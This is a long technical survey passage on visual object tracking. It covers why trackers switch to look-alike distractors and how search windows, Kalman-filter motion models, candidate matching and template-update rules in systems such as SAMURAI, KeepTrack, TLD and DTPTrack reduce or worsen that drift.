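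One explanation is that brain cells tuned to the target's 55 degrees respond almost as strongly to distractors at 50 degrees, so boosting those cells would boost the response to the distractors too. Cells tuned to 60 degrees separate the two better. *Search goal tunes visual features optimally* (2007) derives this mathematically and argues that people do not simply boost the target's own features, because that strategy works less well when the distractors are similar to the target.

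The two-runner example works the same way. In the plane of the first two numbers, t lies 11.5 degrees to one side of the red-vest axis and d lies 11.5 degrees to the other. The half-subtracted description t − ½d lies 31 degrees from the axis on the target's side, well beyond t. A runner with an exaggerated stripe would match this description better than the target does, just as the 60-degree bar matched better than the 55-degree one.

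Psychologists disagree about whether people use a shifted template. York and Becker (2020), in *Top-down modulation of gaze capture*, tested a rival account in which people look for a relation, such as "the bluest thing here". They tracked the gaze of participants searching for a bluish-green target among greener shapes. A plain blue distractor attracted gaze very strongly, even though its colour was too far from the target's for a slightly shifted template to explain the effect. This result is closer to full subtraction, in which a candidate's score keeps rising with the distinguishing feature, however little the candidate otherwise resembles the target.

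On either account, the distractors affect what guides the search. Even with contrast, look-alikes can still mislead people. In *Do you know what you’re looking for?*, when the target was absent, people's first eye movements went to a similar object much more often than to a neutral one. Unlike SiamFC, though, a person can look again before acting.

### Do large pretrained features separate individuals?

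SiamFC and DaSiamRPN used small networks and modest training sets. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learned from huge collections of unlabeled images, and other systems often use their features without further training. If these features separated individuals reliably, the shortcut would mostly affect older trackers.

The most direct test uses the bronze dwarfs of Wrocław, Poland, which has hundreds of these small statues, many made in series that share one style. In *Which Dwarf Is This?*, Kargın (2026) collected 1,691 photographs of 306 of them and identified the statue in each photograph by finding the most similar photograph among the rest. This method picked the right statue 93.1% of the time with DINOv2 and 94.4% with DINOv3. A model whose features encoded only the category "bronze dwarf" would have been right about once in 300 attempts.

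The look-alikes in the collection caused fewer errors than one might expect. DINOv2 most often confused groups of dwarfs from the same series, but confusions within families of similar statues made up only 14% of its errors. Statues with close look-alikes had almost the same error rate as the others (6.9% against 6.8%). In many of the other errors, background filled most of the picture.

Two features of this test make it easier than tracking. A statue stays in one place, so the wall or pavement behind it can help identify it, while two zebras in a herd share the same background. The test also usually included several reference photographs of each statue. When Kargın removed all reference photographs taken by the same person as the query, accuracy fell to 81.8% for DINOv2 and 85.2% for DINOv3. Most of DINOv2's drop came from having fewer references. DINOv2 was right 60% of the time when only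 one photograph of the right statue remained, compared with 92% when there were six or more.

A tracker that stores only the first frame also has a single reference. The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to tracking, because consecutive video frames resemble each other far more than photographs by different tourists do. But the figure does suggest that one view is a weak description of an individual, even with good features.

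The margins can also be very thin. In one photograph that DINOv2 identified correctly, the right group of dwarfs scored higher than a similar group only in the third decimal place. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) reports a more extreme case from an artificial test, in which the correct picture shared the query's arrangement of shapes but none of its colours. DINOv2 often gave both the correct picture and the distractor a similarity above 0.97, and the distractor frequently scored higher. The test concerns the arrangement of shapes, not individual identity, but it confirms that a high similarity score can be almost uninformative unless it is compared with the next-best candidate's score.

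Kargın found the same when the right statue was missing from the collection. With DINOv3, a similarity threshold that accepted 90% of the known statues also accepted 21.6% of the unknown ones. Using the gap in similarity between the best and second-best matches instead reduced this to 7.7%.

Features from large pretrained models also encode much that is unrelated to identity. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) grouped wildlife photographs by their DINOv3 features and found groups within single species. Some groups reflected age or sex, while others reflected pose, such as lying down, or whether the camera had used infrared or a flash. Like the third number in the two-runner example, pose and lighting change for one individual and can be the same for two.

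It may be hard to remove this variation afterwards. Miyaguchi, Maruthaiyannan and Clark (2025), in *DS@GT AnimalCLEF*, trained a small extra network to make the features of two photographs more similar if they show the same animal and less similar if they don't. This raised the average score for known and new individuals by 0.13 when added to a model already specialised in animals, but by only 0.03 when added to DINOv2. Their data was limited, so a larger training set might have done better. *HotSpotter to HardSpotter* (2026) presents a newer method for recognising individual animals, which combines DINOv3 features with separate descriptors of fine texture.

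*DINOv3* (2025) describes a test of how well the model's features track objects without any video training. The test starts from the correct masks in the first frame and passes the labels on to the most similar patches in later frames. At the highest resolution, DINOv3 scored 83.3% on DAVIS, an older benchmark, but only 55.6% on the first version of MOSE, which has crowds and frequent obstructions. Look-alikes are only one possible reason for the difference.

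The network itself may lose some of the information about individual objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a small classifier to judge from DINOv2's features whether two patches of an image belong to the same object. It was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". They then tested it on a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The classifier could tell the cars apart using features from the middle layers, but towards the last layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object.

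This test used a single picture, and using the middle layers for matching might not solve the problem. Li and colleagues think the network separates the identical cars by their positions in the image and discards that information in later layers. A car's position in one frame helps to identify it in the next only if the tracker also has information about how the car and the camera have moved.

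## How position, motion and rival candidates decide between similar objects

When two objects look alike, a tracker can still tell them apart by where each was a moment ago. Most trackers use this information only crudely, by favoring places near the last reported location. SiamFC did this by searching only a cropped region around that location and adding to the scores near it, and trackers published in 2026 still use both methods.

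### The search region and the window

*VPTracker* (2025) writes the usual cropping rule as Sₜ = Crop(Iₜ, Bₜ₋₁), where Iₜ is the new frame and Bₜ₋₁ is the box the tracker predicted in the previous frame, enlarged by some factor. The tracker's last prediction therefore determines the position and size of the area it searches. Cropping saves computation and keeps many look-alikes out of the comparison.

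The bump is usually a Hann window, which is 1 at the centre of the crop and 0 at the edge. Along a straight line outwards, its height is cos²(πd/2), where d is the distance from the centre as a fraction of the distance to the edge. The height falls to 0.9 a fifth of the way out and to 0.2 at about seven tenths.

The common way to combine the two is

final = (1 − w) × score + w × window.

*Transformer Tracking* (2021), which introduced TransT, sets w to 0.49. *SwinTrack* (2021) and *CLDTracker* (2025) use the same formula, and *Tracking Meets LoRA* (2024) also adds the window to the score map. *Joint Feature Learning and Relation Modeling for Tracking* (Ye, Chang and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the score by the window instead. *Drift-Resilient Temporal Priors for Visual Tracking* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still calls the window standard practice. Its supplement gives the window's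 weight as 0.45, which suggests the weighted sum, since a plain product has no weight.

The table shows two situations with w = 0.45. In the first, the target is near the centre and a distractor is far from it. In the second, the target reappears far from the centre after being out of sight, while a distractor is near the centre.

| Situation | Candidate | Score | Window | Weighted sum | Product |
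|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, near the centre | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 1 | Distractor, far off | 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 2 | Target, far off | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Distractor, near the centre | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

In the first situation, the window keeps the tracker on the target even though a distractor matches the target description better. In the second, it makes the tracker pick the distractor, although the target matches better. Improving the embedding wouldn't help in the second situation, because even a perfect score of 1.00 would give the target only 0.64.

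The mistake then gets harder to undo. Suppose the target is 40 pixels wide and the search region is 160 pixels wide, so it extends 80 pixels to either side of its centre. The target has reappeared 56 pixels to the right of the centre, and the distractor is 16 pixels to the left. The next crop is centred on the distractor, which leaves the target 72 pixels away, where the window has fallen to about 0.02. If the two move apart by a few pixels per frame, the target is soon outside the crop and gets no score.

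One remedy is to search a larger area. *Event Stream-based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) describes a tracker that enlarges the next crop by a factor of 1.5 to recapture a lost target, and *VPTracker* proposes searching the whole image. But a wider search brings in more look-alikes, and a rule that widens the search only after a loss needs some sign of the loss, which may be absent when the tracker is following a high-scoring distractor.

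### Two runners cross

This kind of tracker has the most difficulty when two similar objects cross and one hides the other. Suppose two runners in the same kit are each 40 pixels wide. The target runs to the right at 4 pixels per frame, and the distractor, nearer the camera, runs to the left at the same speed. The numbers are horizontal positions in pixels.

| Frame | Target | Distractor | What is visible | Reported location |
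|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 180 | both runners | 100 |
| 5 | 120 | 160 | the runners begin to overlap | 120 |
| 10 | 140 | 140 | only the distractor | 140 |
| 12 | 148 | 132 | the distractor and part of the target | 132 |
| 15 | 160 | 120 | both runners | 120 |
| 21 | 184 | 96 | both runners, but the target's centre is outside the crop | 96 |

In frame 10, the distractor is the only runner the tracker can find. He is in the right place and wears the right kit, so the tracker has no reason to reject him on either score or window. By frame 15 the target is in full view again, but the crop is centred at 124, where the distractor was in frame 14. The window value is 0.99 for the distractor and 0.58 for the target. With w = 0.45, the target would need a score 0.34 higher than the distractor's to win, which is unlikely when both wear the same kit. At 25 frames per second, less than a second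 passes between the first row and the last.

The reported location never jumps. It moves right until frame 10 and then left, as if the target had turned around. A tracker that took account of the target's direction could treat this reversal as some evidence of an error.

### Predicting where the target will be

The usual way to do that is a Kalman filter, a method for estimating something that moves from noisy measurements of it. In tracking, its state typically consists of the position and size of the target's box and the speed at which each is changing. For every frame it does two things:

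1. It predicts the new state by assuming that the speeds stay the same.
2. It corrects the prediction with the box the tracker has found: new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction). The gain K depends on how reliable the filter takes each of the two to be.

If the filter predicts that the runner will be at 124, the tracker finds him at 126 and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 125. When there is no measurement, the filter can only keep predicting. In the example, it would move its estimate of the hidden runner's position by 4 pixels per frame and correctly predict that he will be at 160 in frame 15.

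That works only if the tracker detects that the target is hidden. In frames 10 to 14 it still finds a runner, and if it passes his position to the filter as a measurement, the filter will start predicting movement to the left. The prediction would also be wrong if the two runners met and turned back instead of passing each other. The target then has two plausible positions, but a Kalman filter keeps only one estimate. Particle filters, which keep many guesses, can represent both, but Cao, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Observation-Centric SORT*, note that trackers rarely use them because they need so much computation.

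Cao and colleagues also worked out how quickly the prediction gets worse. If each position estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, the speed calculated from two neighbouring frames has an error of √2σ, and after T frames without a measurement the position is off by about √2Tσ. By this formula, an error of one pixel grows to about 14 pixels within ten frames, which could easily be enough to make a tracker choose the wrong one of two people who have just passed each other. The paper concludes that the error can grow to the size of a pedestrian in that time, which seems too strong, since the pedestrians in its example are about 50 pixels wide.

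Sudden turns break the assumption of constant speed. Singh, Gottumukkala and Maida (2025), in *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods*, tested five trackers that make this assumption on a racquetball, which bounces off the walls and can change direction several times a second. The average distance between the predicted and true positions ranged from 31 pixels for the best tracker to 145 for the worst. There was only one ball, so look-alikes contributed little to this error. Part of it came from frames in which the detector missed the ball. The test covered only four short passages of play.

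Frame rate also matters. At 25 frames per second, most movement is nearly straight from one frame to the next, but at 5 frames per second our runners would overlap for only about two frames, and one of them could turn round between frames. Very high frame rates cause a different problem because objects move so little between frames. In MOT17, a standard set of pedestrian videos, people move only 1.93 pixels sideways per frame on average, so a one-pixel error in position causes a large error in estimated speed.

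A moving camera is another difficulty, because a sudden swing shifts everything in the picture at once and the filter cannot predict it. Some trackers estimate the camera's movement first and subtract it.

### SAMURAI

SAM 2 had no such model of motion. For each frame it proposes several masks, predicts how good each one is, and returns the best. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SAMURAI*, observed that in crowded scenes this favours similarity over a plausible path. Their tracker, also called SAMURAI, adds a Kalman filter and picks the mask with the highest value of

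α × (overlap with the predicted box) + (1 − α) × (SAM 2's own score for the mask).

The overlap is an IoU. The rule has the same form as the window formula, but it favours the target's predicted position instead of its last one, and the weight is much smaller. At α = 0.15, a mask that fits the prediction perfectly can make up for a deficit of at most 0.18 in SAM 2's score, whereas a window with w = 0.45 can make up for 0.82. The scores are not on quite the same scale, but motion is clearly closer to a tie-breaker in SAMURAI. SAMURAI also uses motion only after it has followed the target successfully for some number of frames.

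On LaSOT, raising the motion weight α from 0 to 0.15 increased the AUC from 72.7% to 74.2%, but raising it further reduced the AUC to 73.8% at 0.25 and 72.9% at 0.50. Weighting motion and appearance equally therefore lost most of the gain.

SAMURAI also uses the motion score to choose which past frames to store. A frame enters the memory only if the mask's quality, the evidence that an object is present and the agreement with the predicted motion all pass their thresholds. Yang and colleagues tested the two changes separately:

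| Version | LaSOT, AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| SAM 2.1 | 68.3 |
| + motion in choosing the mask | 70.8 |
| + selective memory | 72.7 |
| + both | 74.2 |

Selecting the memory helped more than using motion to choose between masks. None of this required retraining SAM 2.

In LaSOT's extension, SAMURAI gained most on videos with camera motion, where its AUC rose from 62.8% to 73.1%. This is surprising because camera motion is supposed to be a weakness of Kalman filters. On videos with fast motion, AUC rose from 46.1% to 50.7%. Perhaps most of the camera motion was smooth panning, which a constant speed describes well. The selective memory could also account for much of the gain, because these figures don't separate its effect from the Kalman filter's.

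A motion score can only rank the masks SAM 2 proposes, and it is based only on the target's motion. If a distractor is where the target should be, SAMURAI has no record that the distractor was somewhere else a moment ago.

### KeepTrack

Mayer, Danelljan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Target Candidate Association to Keep Track of What Not to Track*, built a tracker that does keep such a record. KeepTrack follows the distractors as well as the target, so that it can rule them out. It is an addition to SuperDiMP, an improved version of DiMP, and works like this:

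1. SuperDiMP produces its score map. Every local peak with a score of at least 0.05 becomes a candidate, including weak ones. There are usually only a few, and at most about 15.
2. KeepTrack describes each candidate by its score, its position and its appearance.
3. A neural network compares all the candidates in the current frame with all those in the previous one. It adjusts each description in the light of the others, giving a vector hᵢ for each candidate.
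4. The similarity between candidate i in the old frame and candidate j in the new one is Sᵢⱼ = ⟨h′ᵢ, hⱼ⟩, the product of their vectors. An iterative procedure turns these similarities into probabilities for a one-to-one matching. A candidate without a partner goes into a "dustbin", which stands for objects that have just appeared or disappeared.
5. If a match has a probability of at least 0.75, the candidate inherits the identity of its partner. Otherwise it counts as a new object.

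Following the distractors as well as the target helps in step 4. Suppose the previous frame contained the target A and a distractor B, and the new frame contains candidates C and D. A's similarity is 0.6 to C and 0.7 to D, while B's is 0.1 to C and 0.9 to D. A tracker that followed only A would choose D. But matching A with C and B with D gives a total similarity of 1.5, while matching A with D and B with C gives 0.8. D is therefore evidently the distractor, and C is the target.

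As long as KeepTrack can clearly match the target from one frame to the next, a distractor with a somewhat higher score does not replace it. If the target's identity is lost, KeepTrack goes back to appearance and accepts the highest-scoring candidate if it scores at least 0.25. It can later switch to another object if that object scores higher than the chosen one ever has.

Tracking datasets label only the target, so they don't show which distractor in one frame matches which in the next. Mayer and colleagues therefore trained the matching network on both real and artificial pairs of frames. For real pairs, the loss is −log A for the target's match alone, where A is the probability the network gives to the correct pairing. To make artificial pairs, they copied the candidates from one frame, shifted their positions, changed their scores and altered the image. They also removed some candidates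 to imitate objects becoming hidden. Because they knew every correct match in these pairs, they could add up the losses for all of them.

Most of the training footage was too easy to be useful. In 68% of about 2.7 million frames, SuperDiMP found only one candidate, the target. It switched from the target to a distractor only 1,001 times while the target was still among the candidates. But it followed the wrong candidate in 42,000 frames where the right one was available, so wrong choices tended to last. Mayer and colleagues showed the network these failures far more often than they occur in the footage.

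KeepTrack set records on six benchmarks. Its AUC on LaSOT was 67.1%, compared with 63.1% for the published SuperDiMP, but keeping track of distractors accounted for only part of this gain. The next table shows the results as the changes are added one at a time to a retrained SuperDiMP. The NFS benchmark has a lot of fast motion, and UAV123 consists of drone footage.

| Version, AUC (%) | NFS | UAV123 | LaSOT |
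|---|---|---|---|
| SuperDiMP | 64.4 | 68.2 | 63.5 |
| + updating from confident frames | 64.7 | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| + changes to the search region | 65.2 | 69.1 | 65.8 |
| + matching candidates | 66.4 | 69.7 | 67.1 |

Candidate matching contributed 1.3 of the 3.6 points gained on LaSOT. KeepTrack also enlarged the search region and fixed a problem caused by sizing it from the last box. Just before a target disappears behind something, only part of it is visible, so the box shrinks and the next search region shrinks with it. KeepTrack returns the region to its earlier size.

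On UAV123, KeepTrack improved on SuperDiMP by 2.0 points overall but by only 1.7 points in videos labelled as containing similar objects, where one would expect the larger gain. The label may be too broad to pick out the videos in which distractors were likely to mislead the tracker, but these figures support the idea less strongly than the record scores do.

### Where KeepTrack fails

Mayer and colleagues give an example much like the two runners. The target is a person's right hand, and KeepTrack follows all four hands in view correctly until frame 134. In frame 135 the person's hands come together and produce a single peak, which KeepTrack identifies as the target. When the hands separate in frame 143, two candidates appear, but nothing in KeepTrack's record shows which is the right hand.

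In another video, the target stops producing a candidate in frame 77. KeepTrack correctly detects that the target is gone, but a distractor then scores so highly that KeepTrack accepts it as the target. When the real target produces a candidate again in frame 93, KeepTrack continues to follow the distractor.

The first failure involves an internal distractor, and Videnović and colleagues judge that KeepTrack cannot handle these in practice. This may be because KeepTrack is set to treat two peaks on the score map as separate only if they are at least three cells apart, which is about four fifths of the target's width. Parts of one object are often closer together than that.

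### Following distractors or leaving them to memory

Other trackers soon overtook KeepTrack. OSTrack, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2022, has no mechanism for keeping track of distractors, but its larger version reached 71.1% on LaSOT and ran at 58 frames per second, compared with KeepTrack's 18. Huang and colleagues reached 77.5% on LaSOT in 2026. KeepTrack also ranks far below SAMURAI on DiDi.

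Videnović and colleagues think explicit methods such as KeepTrack are at a disadvantage by design. These methods combine several components using hand-written rules, such as KeepTrack's thresholds of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.25, and this prevents them from learning as much as they could. A memory-based model learns how to use the distractors in its stored frames, and it can reject a distractor without first detecting it as a separate peak.

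The scores are inconclusive because the newer trackers also have much better image networks. Ye and colleagues found that pretraining alone raised OSTrack's AUC on LaSOT from 60.4% to 68.7%. That 8.3-point gain is over six times what KeepTrack gained on LaSOT by matching candidates. A fairer test would add KeepTrack's matching to a modern tracker and leave everything else the same.

SAMURAI comes closest to such a test because it adds an explicit motion rule to SAM 2, which has a learned memory. The rule improved tracking, which is evidence that SAM 2's memory had not made position and direction redundant. DAM4SAM, the tracker of Videnović and colleagues, does even better on DiDi without a motion model, but it also has an explicit step that detects distractors to decide what to remember. The most successful designs so far seem to leave the comparison to the network and use simple rules to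 control what it compares.

Neither approach solves the case of the two hands. Once they have touched and separated, their earlier positions don't show which is which, and their appearance may not either. A person would look at which arm each hand is attached to. Mayer and colleagues think such cases need a deeper understanding of the scene.

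## How updating the target description reinforces a mistake

A target's appearance changes during a video. A runner turns sideways or moves from sun into shade, and a description made from the first frame fits him less and less well. A tracker can update the description with what it finds in later frames, but nobody has marked the target in those frames, so it has to learn from its own predictions. When a prediction is wrong, the tracker learns to recognise the wrong object.

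### The template update problem

Matthews, Ishikawa and Baker (2004), in *The Template Update Problem*, set out three ways of dealing with this. Their templates are simple image patches:

1. Never update. The tracker compares every frame with the patch from the first frame.
2. Always update. In each frame, the tracker cuts a new template from wherever it has just placed the target.
3. Update and realign. The tracker finds the target with its current template, then starts from that position and adjusts it to fit the first template. If the two positions nearly agree, it cuts the new template from the corrected one. If they don't, it keeps the old template.

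Small matching errors can add up when the template is constantly updated. Suppose each match is off by half a pixel. With a fixed template, the error stays at half a pixel, but with constant updating, each new template keeps the shift of the one before and adds its own. If all the errors point the same way, the template is 20 pixels off after 40 frames, which is half the width of a 40-pixel target. If they point in random directions, it is typically about 3 pixels off. Realigning removes the shift in each frame before it can add up.

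Matthews and colleagues tried all three methods on a 972-frame video of a car. The fixed template lost the car after frame 312, but the constantly updated one had drifted off it by about frame 200, so updating without realignment was worse than not updating at all. With realignment, the tracker followed the car to the end.

The third method still uses the first template to choose the final position. If the search were perfect, the method would give the same result as never updating. It does better in practice because the search only covers positions near its starting point, and the current template provides a good one.

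However, realignment doesn't help against look-alikes. If the tracker has moved to a second car of the same model, realignment starts at that car and finds a good match for the first template nearby, so the tracker updates the template.

### A running average

Many trackers blend each new view into the old description instead of replacing it. Zhang, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Model Update for Siamese Trackers*, describe this running average as the long-standing default. With an update rate of 0.1, the rule is

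T ← 0.9 T + 0.1 × new patch.

With an update rate of 0.1, the tracker multiplies the weight of everything older by 0.9 at each frame. If it moves to a distractor, the weight of the old description falls to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 after ten frames, and the distractor makes up the other 65%. After 22 frames, the old description is below 10%. At a more typical rate of 0.01, reaching the same levels takes about 105 and 230 frames. Even 230 frames is only about nine seconds of video at 25 frames per second.

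The two runners from the earlier example, the target t = (0.98, 0.20, 0) and the distractor d = (0.98, −0.20, 0), show how this affects the scores. Suppose the tracker starts with t as its description and follows the distractor for a while. The target then faces the camera again, looking exactly as he did in the first frame.

| Frames spent on the distractor | Weight of the original | Target's score | Distractor's score |
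|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.968 | 0.953 |
| 7 | 48% | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.948 | 0.973 |
| 22 | 10% | 0.928 | 0.993 |

The tracker could still recover in the first few frames. From the seventh frame on, the distractor outscores even a perfect view of the target, so going back to the target would lower the score. The distractor's score also keeps rising, which makes the tracker look more and more certain.

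A mistaken update can do more harm in trackers that learn to tell the target from its background. *Tracking Learning Detection* (Kalal, 2011) describes their usual update, which takes the current location as an example of the target and its surroundings as examples of the background. After the tracker switches to a distractor, the real target is often part of those surroundings, so the tracker learns to reject the object it is supposed to follow.

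Self-training means training a model on labels it has produced itself. In the lecture *Tracking*, Matas (2015) classes model updating as essentially semi-supervised learning, with one labelled frame and the rest of the video unlabelled. Self-training can tolerate some wrong labels if they are scattered and fewer than the correct ones, but in tracking the wrong labels come in consecutive frames and all show the same distractor.

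Updating makes some trackers perform worse overall. Zhang and colleagues tested update rates from 0 to 0.2 on VOT2018. SiamFC did best between 0.01 and 0.05, but the version of DaSiamRPN they used did best with no running average.

They then replaced the average with a small network, UpdateNet, which takes the first template, the accumulated one and the newest one, and predicts a template for the next frame. Three versions of it, added to SiamFC, raised the EAO from 0.188 to between 0.205 and 0.214. A fourth version, which predicts a change to the first template instead of a whole new one, reached 0.250, and further training raised that to 0.262. Only the first template is certain to show the target, and most later remedies also keep it in some form.

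### Early remedies

In 2009, Babenko, Yang and Belongie used multiple-instance learning, which labels groups of examples instead of single ones, to deal with imprecise locations in tracking. A slightly misplaced location gives the tracker a poor example of the target, and such examples can degrade its model until it drifts, they explain in a passage quoted in University of Washington lecture slides. Their tracker therefore collects a group of overlapping patches around the reported location and assumes only that at least one of them shows the target properly. This helps if the location is a few pixels off, but not if the tracker is on the wrong runner, because every patch in the group then shows that runner.

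Kalal went further with tracking-learning-detection (TLD), which runs two programs side by side. A tracker follows the object from frame to frame, and a detector searches the whole image for any view of the object collected so far. Two rules, which he calls experts, find the detector's mistakes and turn them into training examples:

- The P-expert assumes that the object moves along a smooth path. If the detector rejects a patch on that path, the patch becomes a new example of the target.
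- The N-expert assumes that the object can be in only one place at a time. It takes the most confident location and labels everything that doesn't overlap it as background.

The experts can also be wrong, and Kalal worked out how many mistakes they can make before learning makes the detector worse. In the simplest case, a fraction ε of each expert's labels is wrong, and each expert misses a fraction ε of the detector's errors. Every round of learning then multiplies the detector's total errors by 2ε. With ε = 0.3, 100 errors fall to 60 and then 36. With ε = 0.6, they grow to 120 and then 144. When Kalal simulated experts with known error rates on a video of a car, the detector improved at rates up to 50% and got worse above that.

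An identity switch can push the experts past this limit because it causes both to make errors at once. The P-expert adds the distractor as an example of the target, and the N-expert adds the real target as an example of the background.

In one of Kalal's tests on real videos, a car chase of almost 10,000 frames with many similar cars, learning raised the detector's precision (the share of its detections that were correct) from 36% to 90%. In another, a short video of a pedestrian, the detector alone had a precision of 100%, but combining it with the tracker reduced this to 22%. The tracker had drifted off the pedestrian near the start and never returned to it.

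To guard against this, TLD starts learning from a stretch of tracking only once the tracked patch is similar enough to the older half of its stored views. A stricter threshold admits fewer mistakes but also excludes new views that the tracker needs. Kalal tested several thresholds by running TLD seven times over a video with four faces, keeping what it had learned each time. At a threshold of 0.95, it learned almost nothing and still found the right face in only 3% of its appearances on the last run. At 0.80, that share rose from 22% to 72% over the seven runs, while precision fell from 100% to 87%.

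### Learning when to update

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *High-Performance Long-Term Tracking with Meta-Updater*, trained a network to make this decision. Their system, LTMU, contains a "meta-updater" that looks at the last 20 frames and answers yes or no to updating on the current one. It uses four kinds of evidence:

- the reported boxes, which show how the object has moved and changed size
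- the highest value on the score map
- the shape of the score map, which a small network reduces to eight numbers
- the difference in appearance between the current patch and the first frame.

A separate network measures the difference in appearance. It stays fixed during the video, so bad updates can't corrupt it. Its training examples included wrong objects that another tracker had scored highly.

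To train the meta-updater, Dai and colleagues ran a tracker on labelled videos. They marked a frame as safe if the reported box had an IoU above 0.5 with the true one, and as unsafe if the two didn't overlap. They left out the cases in between. Because the meta-updater changes which mistakes the tracker makes, they repeated the process three times.

They also counted how often four trackers accepted good and bad frames, first with their own update rules and then with the meta-updater:

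| Tracker | Wrong frames refused: own rule | With meta-updater | Correct frames accepted: own rule | With meta-updater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | 0% | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| ATOM | 31% | 85% | 100% | 89% |
| RTMDNet | 40% | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| LTMU's base tracker | 48% | 86% | 99% | 87% |

The trackers' own rules accept at least half of the wrong frames for updates. The meta-updater rejects most of them, but also rejects about one correct frame in ten. Dai and colleagues argue that losing those correct frames does little harm, since correct frames all show the same target and contain much the same information.

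On LaSOT, the meta-updater raised the system's AUC from 53.9% to 57.2%. Removing the comparison with the first frame from the meta-updater's inputs lowered the AUC to 54.9%, a bigger drop than removing any other input caused. Removing the highest value on the score map, the tracker's usual measure of confidence, lowered it only to 56.1%.

### DTPTrack

Several newer trackers process a few past frames together with the current one. A past frame with a wrong location can still mislead these trackers, even though they have no single template to corrupt. Huang and colleagues built DTPTrack, a module that estimates how much to trust each past frame. In their main version, the tracker receives the first frame, three later frames and the current search region.

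The first part of the module, the Temporal Reliability Calibrator, works in three steps:

1. It divides each past frame into small patches, computes features for them and averages the features of the patches that touch the target's box. This gives one summary vector sᵢ per frame.
2. A small network turns the three later summaries into reliability scores between 0 and 1: [c₁, c₂, c₃] = sigmoid(MLP([s₁, s₂, s₃])). The first frame always has the score c₀ = 1, because a person marked the target in it.
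3. It multiplies each summary by its score, ŝᵢ = cᵢsᵢ, so an unreliable frame contributes less.

The second part, the Temporal Guidance Synthesizer, turns the weighted summaries into a few extra input vectors, or tokens:

P_dyn = P_base + f([ŝ₀, ŝ₁, ŝ₂, ŝ₃]).

P_base is a set of tokens learned in training, and f is another small network. The tracker places the resulting tokens in front of its ordinary image features, and they influence how it processes the search region through attention.

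Huang and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time:

| Version | LaSOT, AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Full module | 74.3 |
| Same five frames, no module | 73.3 |
| Fixed threshold instead of learned scores | 72.0 |
| First frame scored like the others | 73.2 |
| No learned base tokens | 72.7 |

A fixed threshold performed worse than no module. The entire gain disappeared when the network scored the first frame instead of always treating it as reliable.

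The module also improved three existing trackers on LaSOT. OSTrack rose from 69.1% to 70.1%, LoRAT from 71.1% to 71.9%, and ODTrack from 73.2% to 73.7%. OSTrack and LoRAT normally use only the first frame and the current one, so some of their gain may come simply from having more frames. ODTrack, which already used several past frames, gained the least.

The results on DiDi are more relevant to look-alikes. Huang and colleagues report that the module reduced drift (DRE) by a fifth, from 0.100 to 0.080. Robustness rose from 0.809 to 0.840 and Q from 0.668 to 0.680. Since robustness, DRE and NRE add up to 1, false reports of absence (NRE) must also have fallen, from 0.091 to 0.080, so the tracker didn't reduce drift by reporting more absences. It still drifts in about one frame in twelve, and its robustness is well below DAM4SAM's 0.944.

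The formulas suggest why the improvement is modest. The network that scores the three later frames doesn't receive the first frame's summary, so if all three clearly show the same distractor, they match each other and the network can't compare them with the original target. A low score also doesn't remove a frame, because the frame's ordinary features still enter the tracker at full strength. In the published examples of low scores, the target was partly hidden or the image was poor. Such frames are easier to recognise as unreliable than a sharp view of the wrong penguin.

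### When the tracker is confidently wrong

The simplest safeguard is to update only when the tracker's confidence is high, and recent trackers still use it. *T-SiamTPN* (2025) describes a drone tracker that keeps five templates and never changes the first. At fixed intervals, if confidence is above a threshold, it replaces the oldest of the other four with the newest view. The tracker in *MTNet* (2025) is riskier because it can replace the initial template. It switches to the current template after a run of frames with confidence above 0.9, and restores the initial one only after confidence has repeatedly fallen below 0.7. If the tracker is following a convincing look-alike, its confidence may never fall that low.

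This kind of check works for blurred or half-hidden targets, which tend to score badly, but it fails with the two runners. Against the first frame, the target scored 0.80 after turning sideways and the distractor scored 0.92. A threshold of 0.75 would accept both, 0.9 would accept only the distractor, and 0.95 would refuse both, so no threshold accepts only the target. Once the distractor has entered the description, its score rises further.

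Comparing each new view with the first frame has the same weakness if the look-alike resembles the first frame more than the target now does. Dai and colleagues' meta-updater can at least use the object's path as well, but they don't report how many of the wrong frames it accepted were caused by look-alikes. Many of them could well have been.

Keeping the first frame in the description still limits the damage. Suppose the first frame always has 60% of the weight and a running average has the rest. However long the tracker follows the distractor, the stripe's value in the description never falls below 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.04. At that minimum, the target scores 0.968 when he faces the camera again and the distractor scores 0.952, so the tracker can return to him if he is still in the search region. The distractor still scores higher while he runs sideways.

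*FARTrack* (2026) compares several ways of choosing past templates and warns that sampling them at equal intervals can leave out the first one. If tracking then fails for long enough, every template can be wrong. Equal-interval sampling scored 62.1% on LaSOT, only about a point below the best method, so this danger may rarely show up in average scores.

Another option is to require evidence other than appearance. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a drone tracker that blends 2% of each accepted view into its template, and 5% only if a separate check finds that the object moves like a person. That should stop the tracker from learning a tree trunk, but another pedestrian would pass. When the tracker has lost its target, it ignores appearance. If something appears near the predicted position for three frames in a row, as a passer-by easily could, the tracker accepts it and rebuilds the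 template from it.

In *SENTRY*, Alansari, Michael and colleagues (2026) attribute most drift in trackers based on SAM 2 to choosing masks by confidence alone. SENTRY applies a stricter check before storing a mask in memory. It follows the masked object backwards through the last ten frames and compares its path with the target's recent path. A distractor that was recently somewhere else fails the check, even if it looks just like the target. Adding this check raised Q on DiDi by about 0.01 for each of three trackers, including DAM4SAM, which went from 0.694 to 0.705.

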